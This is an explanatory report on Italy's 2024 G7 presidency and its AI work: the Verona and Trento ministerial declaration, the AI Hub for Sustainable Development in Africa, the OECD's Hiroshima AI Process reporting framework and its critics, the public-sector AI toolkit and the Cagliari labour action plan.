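# Italy's 2024 G7 presidency and its work on artificial intelligence

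## What did Italy want from the G7 on AI, and what did ministers agree at Verona and Trento?

Italy held the G7 presidency throughout 2024 and made artificial intelligence one of its main subjects. The G7, or Group of Seven, is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. The heads of government hold a summit every year, and ministers meet separately by field. The summit usually produces a communiqué, and a ministers' meeting usually produces a declaration. These texts are political commitments that no parliament ratifies and no court enforces, so a member that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment.

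The G7 presidency passes to a new country every January. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The country in the chair picks the themes, invites the guests, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts, so it has much influence over what the group discusses. It can also spend its own money on a project and ask the other members to endorse it, as Italy did with its AI Hub for Africa. But every member has to accept the final wording, and the chair cannot give orders to other governments or to companies, or require the next president to continue its work.

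### What Italy inherited and what it wanted

Italy inherited the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders had launched at their May 2023 summit to address the most advanced AI systems, such as the large models behind chatbots. By the end of October 2023, the process had produced guiding principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop these systems. The Code lists 11 voluntary actions. These include identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, including by testing it before release, and publishing what the system can and cannot do. Developers are also meant to use watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated material. The Code included no way to check whether developers that promised to follow it were doing so.

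One of Italy's aims was to fill that gap. Two days before the technology ministers met, Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, in *The G7 Ministerial meeting on Tech and Digital* (2024), proposed mechanisms for "voluntary monitoring" of the Code's adoption, along with a toolkit to help governments use AI ethically in their own work. The industry ministry also wanted to get small firms to adopt AI. Its other interest was Africa, which came out of the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme of investment and cooperation with African countries. Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, also put AI's effect on jobs on the year's agenda, and that subject went to the labour ministers.

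The meetings that mattered for AI ran from March to October.

| Date in 2024 | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 March | Verona and Trento | Industry, technology and digital ministers | Declaration with two annexes on AI |
| 13–15 June | Apulia | Heads of government | Summit communiqué; address by Pope Francis |
| 12–13 September | Cagliari | Labour ministers | Action plan on AI at work |
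| 10 October | Rome | Industry and technology ministers | Report on AI in small firms |
| 15 October | Cernobbio | Digital ministers | Toolkit for AI in government |

### Two days in Verona and Trento

Adolfo Urso, the minister of enterprises, chaired the industry day in Verona under the motto "Growing Together". Decode39 (2024), an Italian foreign-policy news site, reported that the talks covered AI in industry, supply chain security and digital development in Africa. Business leaders from the G7 countries met the ministers privately that day and gave them a statement on the prosperity AI could bring if governments and companies worked together to limit the risks. In his summary afterwards, Urso also emphasised AI's benefits for productivity, efficiency, innovation and scientific discovery.

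Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation, chaired the second day in Trento, which dealt with AI in government, digital public services and the Code of Conduct. The ministers adopted a single text for both days, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024). It lists Brazil, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates as guests, together with the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. The OECD, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) supplied expertise. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that does much of the G7's analysis on AI.

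Much of the declaration covers subjects other than AI, including quantum computing, satellites, undersea cables and a new contact group on semiconductors. On AI, the ministers committed to balancing fostering innovation with "the need for appropriate guardrails", but they did not define guardrails or say who should create them. They named dangers including disinformation, bias, cyber threats, loss of privacy and greater social and economic inequality.

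G7 members' approaches to AI differed too much in March 2024 for the ministers to agree on common rules. In the same text, they recognised that their approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". The European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, a binding law with fines, on 13 March, the day before the Verona session. The United States was relying on an executive order and on promises from companies, and Britain was leaving the matter to its existing regulators. The ministers therefore asked for "interoperability" between national frameworks, meaning that the different systems should at least be compatible.

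### Firm tasks and soft ones

Common rules were out of reach, so the substance of the declaration is in the tasks ministers assigned. Their wording ranges from an instruction with a deadline to little more than a polite acknowledgement.

| Item | Ministers' words | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI in small firms | "endorse the proposal" to develop it | End of 2024 |
| Toolkit for AI in government (Annex 2) | "to be finalised during the Italian G7 Presidency" | End of 2024 |
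| Monitoring of the Code (Annex 3) | "identify, develop, and introduce" tools | None |
| Spreading the Code (Annex 3) | "promote the dissemination" | None |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | "pleased to continue gathering ideas" | None |

Under Annex 2, the toolkit was to help officials judge whether AI suits a given public service, work out what skills and kinds of staff they would need, and see which policies might have to be in place. The ministers openly acknowledged obstacles including tight budgets, poor data, inadequate training and AI systems that nobody can properly explain. They were much vaguer about using government data to develop AI, a topic that the toolkit "may also explore". The OECD and UNESCO delivered the toolkit in October 2024, within the deadline.

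Annex 3 sets out three actions on the Hiroshima process. The first is to publicise the principles and the Code through events and an online resource. The second is the most important. The ministers wanted tools for monitoring how organisations apply the Code, partly to hold developers to account and partly to learn whether the Code has any effect. The third is to work with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI (an international forum) on joint projects against disinformation and other problems.

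The strength of the ministers' commitment varies between passages. In the annex they undertook to "introduce" monitoring tools, but in the body of the declaration they "look forward" to continuing work that includes developing them. The wording is weaker still in the UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024), a list of outcomes published the same day, in which ministers would "explore" the development of such mechanisms. Italy's wording also changed, from "voluntary monitoring" on 13 March to monitoring of "voluntary adoption" when its Department for Digital Transformation announced the *Ministerial Declaration on Industry, Technology, and Digital* (2024). Read literally, the later wording is stronger, since developers could choose whether to sign up but not whether anyone checked. The declaration does not settle whether developers who signed up could refuse monitoring, because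 it covers only organisations that commit "on a voluntary basis" and the ministers attached no penalty. The work led to a public reporting framework at the OECD.

### The report on small firms

The declaration's clearest mandate was for the small-firms report, due by the end of the year. The report was meant to improve ministers' understanding of how technical cooperation and voluntary exchanges of knowledge help firms adopt AI; compare what G7 governments were already doing for small firms, with case studies; gather the views of small firms and others on the obstacles; and recommend ways to support small firms that adopt AI.

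The report arrived on time. Urso reconvened the industry and technology ministers in Rome on 10 October, and they "welcomed" it, according to the chair's summary (G7, 2024). The summary covers the report in one sentence, which includes none of its findings and no commitment by any government to act on its recommendations. It covers semiconductors in much more detail. The ministers endorsed priority areas for joint semiconductor research and a system for sharing information in a crisis, and they noted Canada's strong interest in continuing the work in 2025. Italy kept its promise to produce a report on AI, but the Rome meeting set up no way to find out whether any small firms adopted AI because of it.

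### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

The AI Hub was the most tentatively worded item in March 2024, described as a "proposal" of the Italian presidency on which Italy would keep collecting ideas. It was also the item that later received a statute, a budget and an office.

*G7 consensus reached on advancing AI for sustainable development*, a press release carried by Eco-Business, went further than the declaration by stating that Italy and UNDP would design the Hub with African countries during 2024. On 14 June the G7 leaders, meeting in Apulia, "welcomed" Italy's decision to establish it, according to a presentation by UNDP (2025). UNDP has since called the Hub "G7-endorsed" on the basis of that welcome. In July UNDP (2024) published a first report on the Hub's design, with initial suggestions and feedback from people working on AI in Africa.

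At the time of the Rome meeting in October, the news agency Italpress ran the headline *G7 Industry, Urso "The AI Hub for Africa has commenced"*. The chair's summary of the same meeting reports only "significant progress in the co-design", and the Hub had still not opened when Italy's presidency ended.

The Hub's core funding is Italian and began in 2025. In March of that year the government created the Hub programme through a decree-law, an emergency measure that lapses unless parliament converts it into ordinary law within 60 days. The text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), Italy's official journal, cites the G7 declaration of 15 March 2024 as one of its grounds and authorises €5,281,400 a year from 2025, out of funds set aside for the enterprise ministry. Decode39's *New Italy's AI hub drives sustainable growth in Africa* rounds this to €5 million. Parliament converted the decree into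 law 69 of 9 May 2025, and a summary by the lower house, the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di reclutamento e funzionalità delle pubbliche amministrazioni* (2025), lists the Hub among the law's provisions. The G7 declaration was not binding, so the funding depended on an Italian government that already wanted the project, and the law placed no obligation on the other six members.

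The Hub opened at UNDP's premises in Rome on 20 June 2025, with 500 people attending. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) counts 25 partnerships with companies and African institutions on that day. It also mentions an arrangement with the European Commission and an agreement between the Italian ministry and Microsoft, but gives no sum for either. UNDP runs the Hub, which works with the 14 African countries then in the Mattei Plan. The Hub's main early offer was a six-month programme that gave start-ups with a working AI product access to computing power and advice.

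The partners describe its purpose somewhat differently. Under the Italian decree, the programme is meant to promote technology transfer to African countries through business alliances. Marcos Neto, a senior UNDP official, said at the launch that the Hub strengthens data, computing power, skills and partnerships "rather than transferring technology". Both descriptions can be partly right, but an Italian industry ministry and a UN development agency have different reasons for taking part.

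UNDP's *The G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development officially opens in Rome* (2025), a notice from three days before the opening, reports that Urso spoke of the Hub supporting around 500,000 local start-ups over three years. Three years of the Italian appropriation comes to about €32 per start-up. Partners will also contribute, but it is hard to see how their contributions could turn this into meaningful support for so many firms.

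According to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026), the first year's cohort had 130 start-ups, which used processors on Leonardo, a supercomputer at the Italian research consortium CINECA, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. The cohort was about 0.03% of the target number of firms, with a third of the time gone.

Some of the 130 start-ups received practical help. Crane AI Labs processed Luganda, a Ugandan language, on the Leonardo supercomputer. According to UNDP, this was the first time an African language company had run a model on a European supercomputer of this kind. DeepLeaf, a Moroccan firm whose software detects crop disease, signed an agreement with an Italian agricultural institute to validate its models. The agreement was one of seven partnerships from a June 2026 meeting in Bologna, which Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also publicised. In August, UNDP's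 *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026) credited DeepLeaf with reaching millions of farmers. These accounts come from the agency that runs the Hub, and they do not separate what the start-ups achieved because of the Hub from what they would have achieved without it.

Larger sums have since been linked to the Hub, though mostly as plans. Early in 2026 iAfrica reported that Italy was preparing a programme for African start-ups, with an initial €50 million venture fund from private investors. In September, Capital FM's *Italy Commits Sh10 Billion to Ai Infrastructure in Africa* (2026) reported that Italy had promised 10 billion Kenyan shillings, more than €50 million, for AI infrastructure in 14 African countries. The Hub also covers 14 countries, but the report does not mention it, so the money may well go through other channels. The same month, according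 to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026), the Hub joined the African Development Bank, Google and the training company Apolitical in offering free AI courses to African officials.

The most ambitious of these plans is AI 10 Billion, which the Hub and the African Development Bank launched in Nairobi in February 2026. It aims to raise $1 billion a year for ten years from governments, development banks and private investors, and its sponsors say it can contribute to 25 million jobs. In October a UNDP delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the scheme "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Work is to begin in five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027.

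## How did a voluntary code for AI developers become a public reporting system?

The ministers at Trento asked for tools to monitor the Code of Conduct but did not specify what kind. Inspections, outside audits or a survey would all have fitted the wording. The G7 ended up with a questionnaire that organisations fill in about themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers.

### Drafting and testing in 2024

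The G7's digital and technology working group, which Italy chaired, asked the OECD for a draft. Seventeen organisations helped to shape it, according to Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The organisations included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so some of the companies that the G7 wanted to monitor helped to shape the questions. Two Italian firms, iGenius and Leonardo, also took part, as did SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how developers manage risk.

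At the Apulia summit in June, G7 leaders repeated the commitment to a reporting framework and promised a "brand", a label to identify participating organisations. A pilot followed over the summer. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists 20 participants from ten countries, which did not include Italy or France. The participants included AI developers, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that specialise in AI auditing.

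The pilot probably began on 19 July. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation's *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting’s Joint Statement* (2024) and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* both give that date, but the UK overview gives 9 July. The pilot closed on 6 September, and G7 members received the results on 18 September.

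The changes planned after the pilot suggest that testers found the draft long and repetitive. The OECD was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, shorten it where possible, build an easier online form and propose the brand, but none of these changes involved checking whether the answers were true.

When the digital ministers met at Cernobbio on 15 October, the Italian department expected to finish the framework "in the remaining months of the Italian Presidency". The OECD published its report on the pilot on 23 December. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the public launch date as 7 February 2025, five weeks after Italy's presidency ended and just before an international AI summit in Paris. The OECD's permanent staff could continue the work regardless of who held the chair, which is a practical advantage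 of giving it to an organisation outside the G7.

### How the framework works

The first version had 39 questions under seven themes, which together cover the Code's 11 actions. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, describes the themes roughly as follows.

| Theme | What organisations describe |
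|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How they look for risks and test for them |
| Risk management and information security | How they handle security flaws and privacy incidents |
| Transparency reporting | What they publish about a system's abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | Who is responsible, and how they respond to failures |
| Content authentication and provenance | How they tell users that material comes from AI |
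| Research and investment | What they spend effort on to make AI safer |
| Human and global interests | How they try to spread AI's benefits |

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. "Advanced" excludes very little, because the OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Organisations that have filed reports include Google, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

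The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. The OECD states on the page listing the reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. The submitting organisation alone is responsible for accuracy and must leave out anything confidential. An organisation that displays the brand has taken part, but the OECD has not endorsed its practices or certified that it complies with the Code.

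### What a reader can learn from the answers

Risk identification is the theme closest to the Code's purpose. The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* required companies to explain how they classify and find AI risks, and how they test whether a system is ready to leave development. One form of testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The framework also included a yes-or-no question on whether companies use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to spot risks.

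In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic begins its answer on classifying risks with "Please see" and refers readers to sections of its own transparency material for its evaluation methods and metrics. On incident reports, it answered "Yes". Someone who read only the OECD form would learn that Anthropic has a process but would have to look elsewhere for the details.

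A very small firm gave a more informative answer in the 2026 round. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* quotes the firm, without naming it, on how it assesses each AI tool. The firm looks at which other tools and connections the system can reach, and "what it could do without human action". Another company could copy this brief method or ask the firm how it works in practice.

The contrast shows that the quality of an answer depends heavily on how a company chose to fill in the form. It does not show that the small firm is safer, because the two answered different versions of the questionnaire a year apart and Anthropic had published much of its material elsewhere. Length is no better guide to a company's safety. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's 2025 report at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed 43 pages although it marked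 several sections as not applicable.

About a third of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined relied heavily on links. A company can edit or delete a linked page, so readers may struggle to find out later what the company had told the public. Large firms with the most documents of their own tended to link most, so some of the companies best able to give detailed answers gave fewer details on the form itself.

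### The first round, and a disputed number

When the OECD launched the framework, 13 companies had pledged to report, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twelve had done so by 23 April 2025, about a week after the deadline, and Amazon followed at the end of October. Seven organisations that had not pledged at launch also reported in time for the first publication. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced that publication and named the 19 organisations. The total reached 20 in May and 25 by the end of the year.

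The OECD's study of that first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), correctly gives the number of submissions as 20 in its abstract. The OECD's overview page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives 25, which is the total for the year. It includes five reports that appeared between 15 October and 29 December 2025, after the study, which is dated 25 September.

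A summary of the study, OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes a wide range of practices. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. Companies selling to consumers often published documents on how their models work, while suppliers to other businesses mostly disclosed this information in contracts, which the public does not see.

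The study found limited progress on one of the Code's specific actions, which called for watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar techniques where feasible. Most organisations told users through their policies or product design that AI was involved. But 18 months after the G7 adopted the Code, few participants could report using the technical methods widely, and these were mostly at the pilot stage in larger firms. Companies reported this themselves, so self-reporting does sometimes reveal unflattering facts.

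### What version 2.0 changed

In interviews with staff from 11 of the first 19 participants, Ema and colleagues heard complaints that the form was too long, that some questions were unclear and that others overlapped. Staff did not know whether to describe a particular model or the whole company. The reports reflected this uncertainty. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 organisations that described company-wide practices, ten that mixed these with details of specific models, and one that wrote mainly about models.

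The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot in seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. For example, a transport operator that deploys someone else's model no longer has to work out how to describe training data it has never seen. The form also covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

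The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one applies it. This makes the answers easier to compare, though the tick-box answers are no better verified than the written ones.

The OECD (2026) wanted the simpler version to attract small and medium-sized firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. By 19 November 2026, fewer than half of them had a new report on the OECD's list, a smaller share than in the previous round. Mistral AI, which had helped to draft the original framework, was among those missing. Some may still report, since the cut-off for the OECD's next study has moved from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

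The OECD published 31 reports from the June to September round on 2 October, and four more followed in November. Nine of the 31 came from France, which had none in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. Japan, which began the Hiroshima process, had supplied the most in the first year. A government's encouragement evidently helps, so it is odd that no organisation listed under Italy had reported in either year. No organisation listed under the United Kingdom had reported either. About a third of the 2025 participants, including SoftBank and Amazon, had not filed again by mid-November, although Amazon's first report was then barely a year old.

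The most detailed findings so far from the 2026 round concern agents. According to the OECD, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them, with uses from customer service to healthcare. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks that agents create. Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can access and the other systems it connects to. Such assessments matter because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's payment system. The other 18 may do them without having described them.

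### Can self-reporting show that a company is safe?

The main objection to the framework is that honest reporting does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, and the OECD has no procedure for detecting dishonest answers. The independent studies largely support this objection.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses from people in the AI field, and interviewed developers, deployers and others. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. Part of the problem was that many questions could be answered by confirming that an organisation does something, without giving any detail. On privacy, for instance, companies tended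 to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they keep personal details out of a model's answers.

A second criticism concerns which risks companies discuss. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, describes the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". It calls the framework an initial attempt to standardise what companies disclose about managing AI risks, and recommends asking companies to state which risks they face and which safeguards address them. Without that link, a long list of safeguards may leave the most serious risk uncovered.

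Their own data suggest that this is a real danger. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies in early 2026. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. These percentages do not describe the Hiroshima reports, because the study covers annual reports and other corporate documents and excludes leading developers that are not publicly listed. But they show how much companies leave out when they can choose which risks to mention.

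Defenders reply that the framework was never an audit. Ema and colleagues regard it as a way to give companies credit for openness, and suggest that external audits might work better through separate mechanisms. They had tried out a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, where some participants objected strongly. The objectors worried that companies would write for the score, or that admitting weaknesses frankly would lower it. Those worries are reasonable when scores are crude, but the OECD launched the framework partly so that companies could be compared, which is of limited use if nobody may conclude that one company does better than another.

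The evidence for internal benefits is somewhat better. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Ema and colleagues heard similar accounts. These accounts come from organisations that volunteered, and often from the people who wrote the reports, so they are probably favourable. I would not dismiss them, though, because a company whose lawyers and engineers have never discussed who can stop a release has a problem, and answering a questionnaire might expose it. We don't know whether better coordination leads to safer systems.

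The defenders have a stronger argument from climate reporting. Companies at first disclosed their emissions in inconsistent ways, then a common framework made the reports comparable, and governments eventually made reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite research on the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report. On this view, the Hiroshima framework is an early stage in the development of stricter requirements. But the British result came from compulsory reporting, and no G7 text commits members to require reporting for AI.

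Version 2.0 also overlaps with the EU's AI Act. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared it with the Act and its accompanying code of practice in June 2026. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company that already complies with EU law can reuse much of its evidence, which makes a report less work to produce. Outsiders benefit mainly because anyone can read a Hiroshima report, whereas companies give much of their technical documentation under the Act to regulators.

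The reporting system could be modestly improved without turning the OECD into an inspector. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether anyone independent has audited parts of their report and, if so, who, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell outside evidence from the company's own claims. They also suggest that governments consider good reports when buying AI systems or funding projects. The Hiroshima process's Friends Group has 57 member countries, so there are many potential buyers, and a contract would give companies a stronger reason to take part than a label does.

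### Frontier AI security in 2026

France's G7 presidency brought more attention to the security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, the day after version 2.0 launched. They stressed that AI systems must be secure against misuse and vulnerabilities, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026).

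At their summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June, the leaders tasked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models from firms such as Anthropic. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) adds that the leaders wanted financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about AI risks.

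As far as is known, the reporting framework's part in the French programme was its relaunch alongside the Paris meeting. The framework is poorly suited to the work that the leaders assigned at Evian. A bank preparing for AI-assisted attacks needs prompt, specific warnings about what a new model can do, including details that would help an attacker if they became public. The Hiroshima reports are public, and the OECD invites updates only once a year and instructs companies to leave out sensitive information.

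## What did the G7 produce on AI in government and at work, and what came of it?

Italy's presidency also produced an action plan on AI in the workplace and a toolkit for governments that use AI in their own services. Neither is binding, so their effect depends on whether employers or governments acted on them.

### The toolkit for governments

The *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), written by the OECD and UNESCO, fulfilled Annex 2 of the Trento declaration. In April 2024 Italy sent G7 members a questionnaire with 21 questions, most of which asked them to choose from or rank a list of answers. The OECD and UNESCO combined the replies with their own earlier work. G7 leaders welcomed the toolkit in June, before it was published, and the digital ministers launched it at their October meeting.

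On strategy, the toolkit advises governments to decide what they want from AI, consult the people who will use it and make clear who is in charge. Canada, France, Japan and the United States had divided responsibility among several institutions, while Britain, Germany and Italy each had a lead body. The OECD and UNESCO do not recommend either arrangement over the other, because the choice depends on how a country's administration already works.

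The advice on data is to check that records are accurate, complete and up to date before training a system on them, and to help departments share their data. Governments need technical specialists, but also managers and service designers who understand AI. They should also include trustworthiness requirements when they buy AI. UNESCO offers an ethical impact assessment for this purpose, and one of its first questions is whether automation is the best solution.

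The examples on oversight are the most useful part because another government could copy them fairly directly. Canadian federal departments must complete a risk questionnaire before they deploy an automated decision system, and must publish the result. People affected by a decision can ask for a plain-language explanation. When an algorithm influences an administrative decision, French authorities must say so in the decision. Britain requires government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools that significantly affect decisions or interact directly with the public. But no G7 member reported having national policies and processes for auditing AI in government, so much of this oversight depends on departments describing their own systems.

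### An Italian example, stage by stage

The toolkit's last chapter divides an AI project into five stages: framing the problem, generating ideas, prototyping, piloting and scaling up. The OECD and UNESCO do not follow any real project through all five, but one of their Italian examples can illustrate what the advice would mean in practice.

INPS, Italy's social security agency, receives more than 4 million certified emails a year, which have the same legal standing in Italy as registered letters. Employees used to read each one and direct it to one of 450 local offices. An AI system now analyses the content of each message and chooses the office.

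Framing the problem means working out what is going wrong, and for whom, before choosing a technology. Four million emails a year is about 16,000 every working day. An agency handling that many would also want to know how long sorting takes and how often messages reach the wrong office, because without those figures it cannot later tell whether AI has helped.

Officials then consider possible solutions, including ones without AI. The agency could ask people to pick a subject from a menu, which would be cheaper, but many people do not know which office handles their case. If AI still looks better, officials need to check the available data. Old emails, matched with the offices that eventually dealt with them, would be an obvious source.

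A prototype could then sort a batch of old messages so that staff could compare its results with the correct ones. Privacy becomes a practical problem at this stage because letters to a social security agency contain many details about health, income and family. In a pilot, the system would handle live mail for a few offices while employees corrected its mistakes. The pilot might reveal a type of request that was too rare in the old data for the system to learn.

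Scaling up would extend the system to all 450 offices. By then the agency should have decided who is responsible when a claim is sent to the wrong place and how staff can overrule the software. The toolkit also recommends monitoring the system and consulting users throughout. For an email sorter, this would mean rechecking accuracy whenever benefit rules change, because people would start sending new kinds of emails.

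OECD and UNESCO report that the INPS system speeds up replies and gives employees more time for other work, and that other administrations could adopt it. They give no error rate or figure for the time saved, and they list no obstacles specific to the project. They identify five obstacles for G7 governments in general: inadequate infrastructure, difficulty buying AI, skills shortages, poor data management and weak monitoring.

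### Mostly examples, few results

The toolkit is largely a collection of examples that governments chose to report. About half of the reported uses were meant to make internal operations more efficient, roughly a fifth to support oversight, such as detecting fraud, and another fifth to make public services more responsive. Only a minority were meant to improve policymaking. These shares reflect what governments hoped to achieve and exclude unreported projects.

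When the examples include numbers, they usually measure how much people use a system or how big the problem is. Aidan, a chatbot that answers questions about American student aid, had dealt with more than 2.6 million people in just over two years, but that figure doesn't measure how many got a correct answer. The entry on the US Treasury's system for catching cheque fraud gives the number of suspicious activity reports in 2022, over 680,000, but not how much money the system recovered. The figures for a German system that looks for illegal wildlife sales come closer to measuring results. It checked about 50,000 online advertisements in its first few weeks and identified more than 1,000 protected species, but the entry doesn't include how many of the sales were illegal or how many the authorities stopped.

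The OECD and UNESCO are fairly open about this weakness. They write that the return on investment from AI against fraud and corruption "remains unclear", and that where governments do not use AI, the reason may be that it is unsuitable. The toolkit is therefore more useful to an official planning a project than to a finance ministry deciding whether it is worth the money.

The toolkit's influence on later policy is hard to trace because members already had their own plans. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) records what members did in the 11 months after the summit. Canada launched an AI strategy for its federal public service in March 2025, but the toolkit had already reported the schedule for it, so work on the strategy had begun before the toolkit came out. Britain published an AI "playbook" for civil servants in February 2025, building on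 an earlier British framework.

Two of the toolkit's main American examples were out of date within six months of publication. The toolkit presents President Biden's executive order on AI, and a memorandum that required federal agencies to test and monitor their systems, as examples of safeguards. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025 and replaced the memorandum in April with one that loosened the rules.

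Canada held the next presidency and hosted the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, where G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that promised to speed up the use of AI in government. Canada also committed to running a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to find solutions to the obstacles that public bodies face. The toolkit had already described many of those obstacles, which suggests that members now wanted working solutions more than another guide.

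### What labour ministers agreed at Cagliari

At the Apulia summit, G7 leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work. The leaders wanted concrete actions to support decent jobs, workers' rights and access to retraining, and to address the risks to labour markets. The ministers agreed the plan at Cagliari on 12 and 13 September 2024 and attached it to their declaration, *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024).

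The leaders had asked for concrete actions, but the ministers produced "policy options for G7 members to consider". The plan contains 27 measures under six headings, all introduced as "actions to consider". None has a deadline or a budget. A third of them begin with "promoting" or "encouraging", so a government could probably claim to have carried those out without doing much.

Some measures are still more specific than others.

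| Subject | Main measures | Concrete step? | Date | Body named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Short AI qualifications, apprenticeships and mid-career retraining | Yes, but no number of places | None | Employment services, as one channel |
| Job quality and job losses | Track AI's effects; support and retrain displaced workers | Yes, but no funding | None | ILO and OECD, to support the tracking |
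| Safety at work | Stronger enforcement with effective sanctions; audits of AI systems | Yes | None | Labour authorities |
| Management by algorithm | Standards for testing hiring and staff-management systems; telling workers about AI | Yes | None | Employers, for telling workers |
| Social dialogue | Consult workers when adopting AI; build expertise among unions and employers | In general terms | None | None |

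The ILO is the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Social dialogue means consultation and bargaining among governments, employers and unions.

The passages on management by algorithm are the most thoughtful. Employers increasingly use software to recruit, monitor and assess staff. The ministers recognised that this can increase time pressure and shift power towards managers. They also noted that automating routine tasks can make a job more tiring, because those tasks give people a rest from harder ones. They said employers should remain responsible for employment decisions even when an AI system makes them.

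A warehouse worker might lose her job after software rates her as too slow. Under the plan, governments would encourage her employer to tell her about the software and to explain its rating if she asked. They would also promote human oversight of such systems and clearer ways to seek redress. But the plan gives her no right to any of this, so she would have to rely on national or EU law, which the ministers agreed might need changing where there are gaps.

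On social dialogue, the ministers cited a 2023 OECD paper by Lane, Williams and Broecke, based on surveys of employers and workers. Workers reported better outcomes from AI in firms that consulted them or their representatives. This is a good reason to take consultation seriously, but it does not prove that consultation caused the better outcomes, since firms that consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

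The plan also covers workers outside the G7 who label and review the data used to train AI systems. The ministers wrote that companies should give the people in their AI supply chains well-paid work and the ability to report abuses. But the corresponding measure only calls for cooperation between richer and poorer countries, and none of the 27 measures deals directly with pay.

### Unions, employers and civil society

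Labour 7 and Business 7, which represent trade unions and employers' organisations from the G7 countries, welcomed the plan in a joint statement, *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue*. They called the plan the first international initiative of its kind with a strong focus on labour, and urged governments to take concrete action and set up a way to follow up on it over the years.

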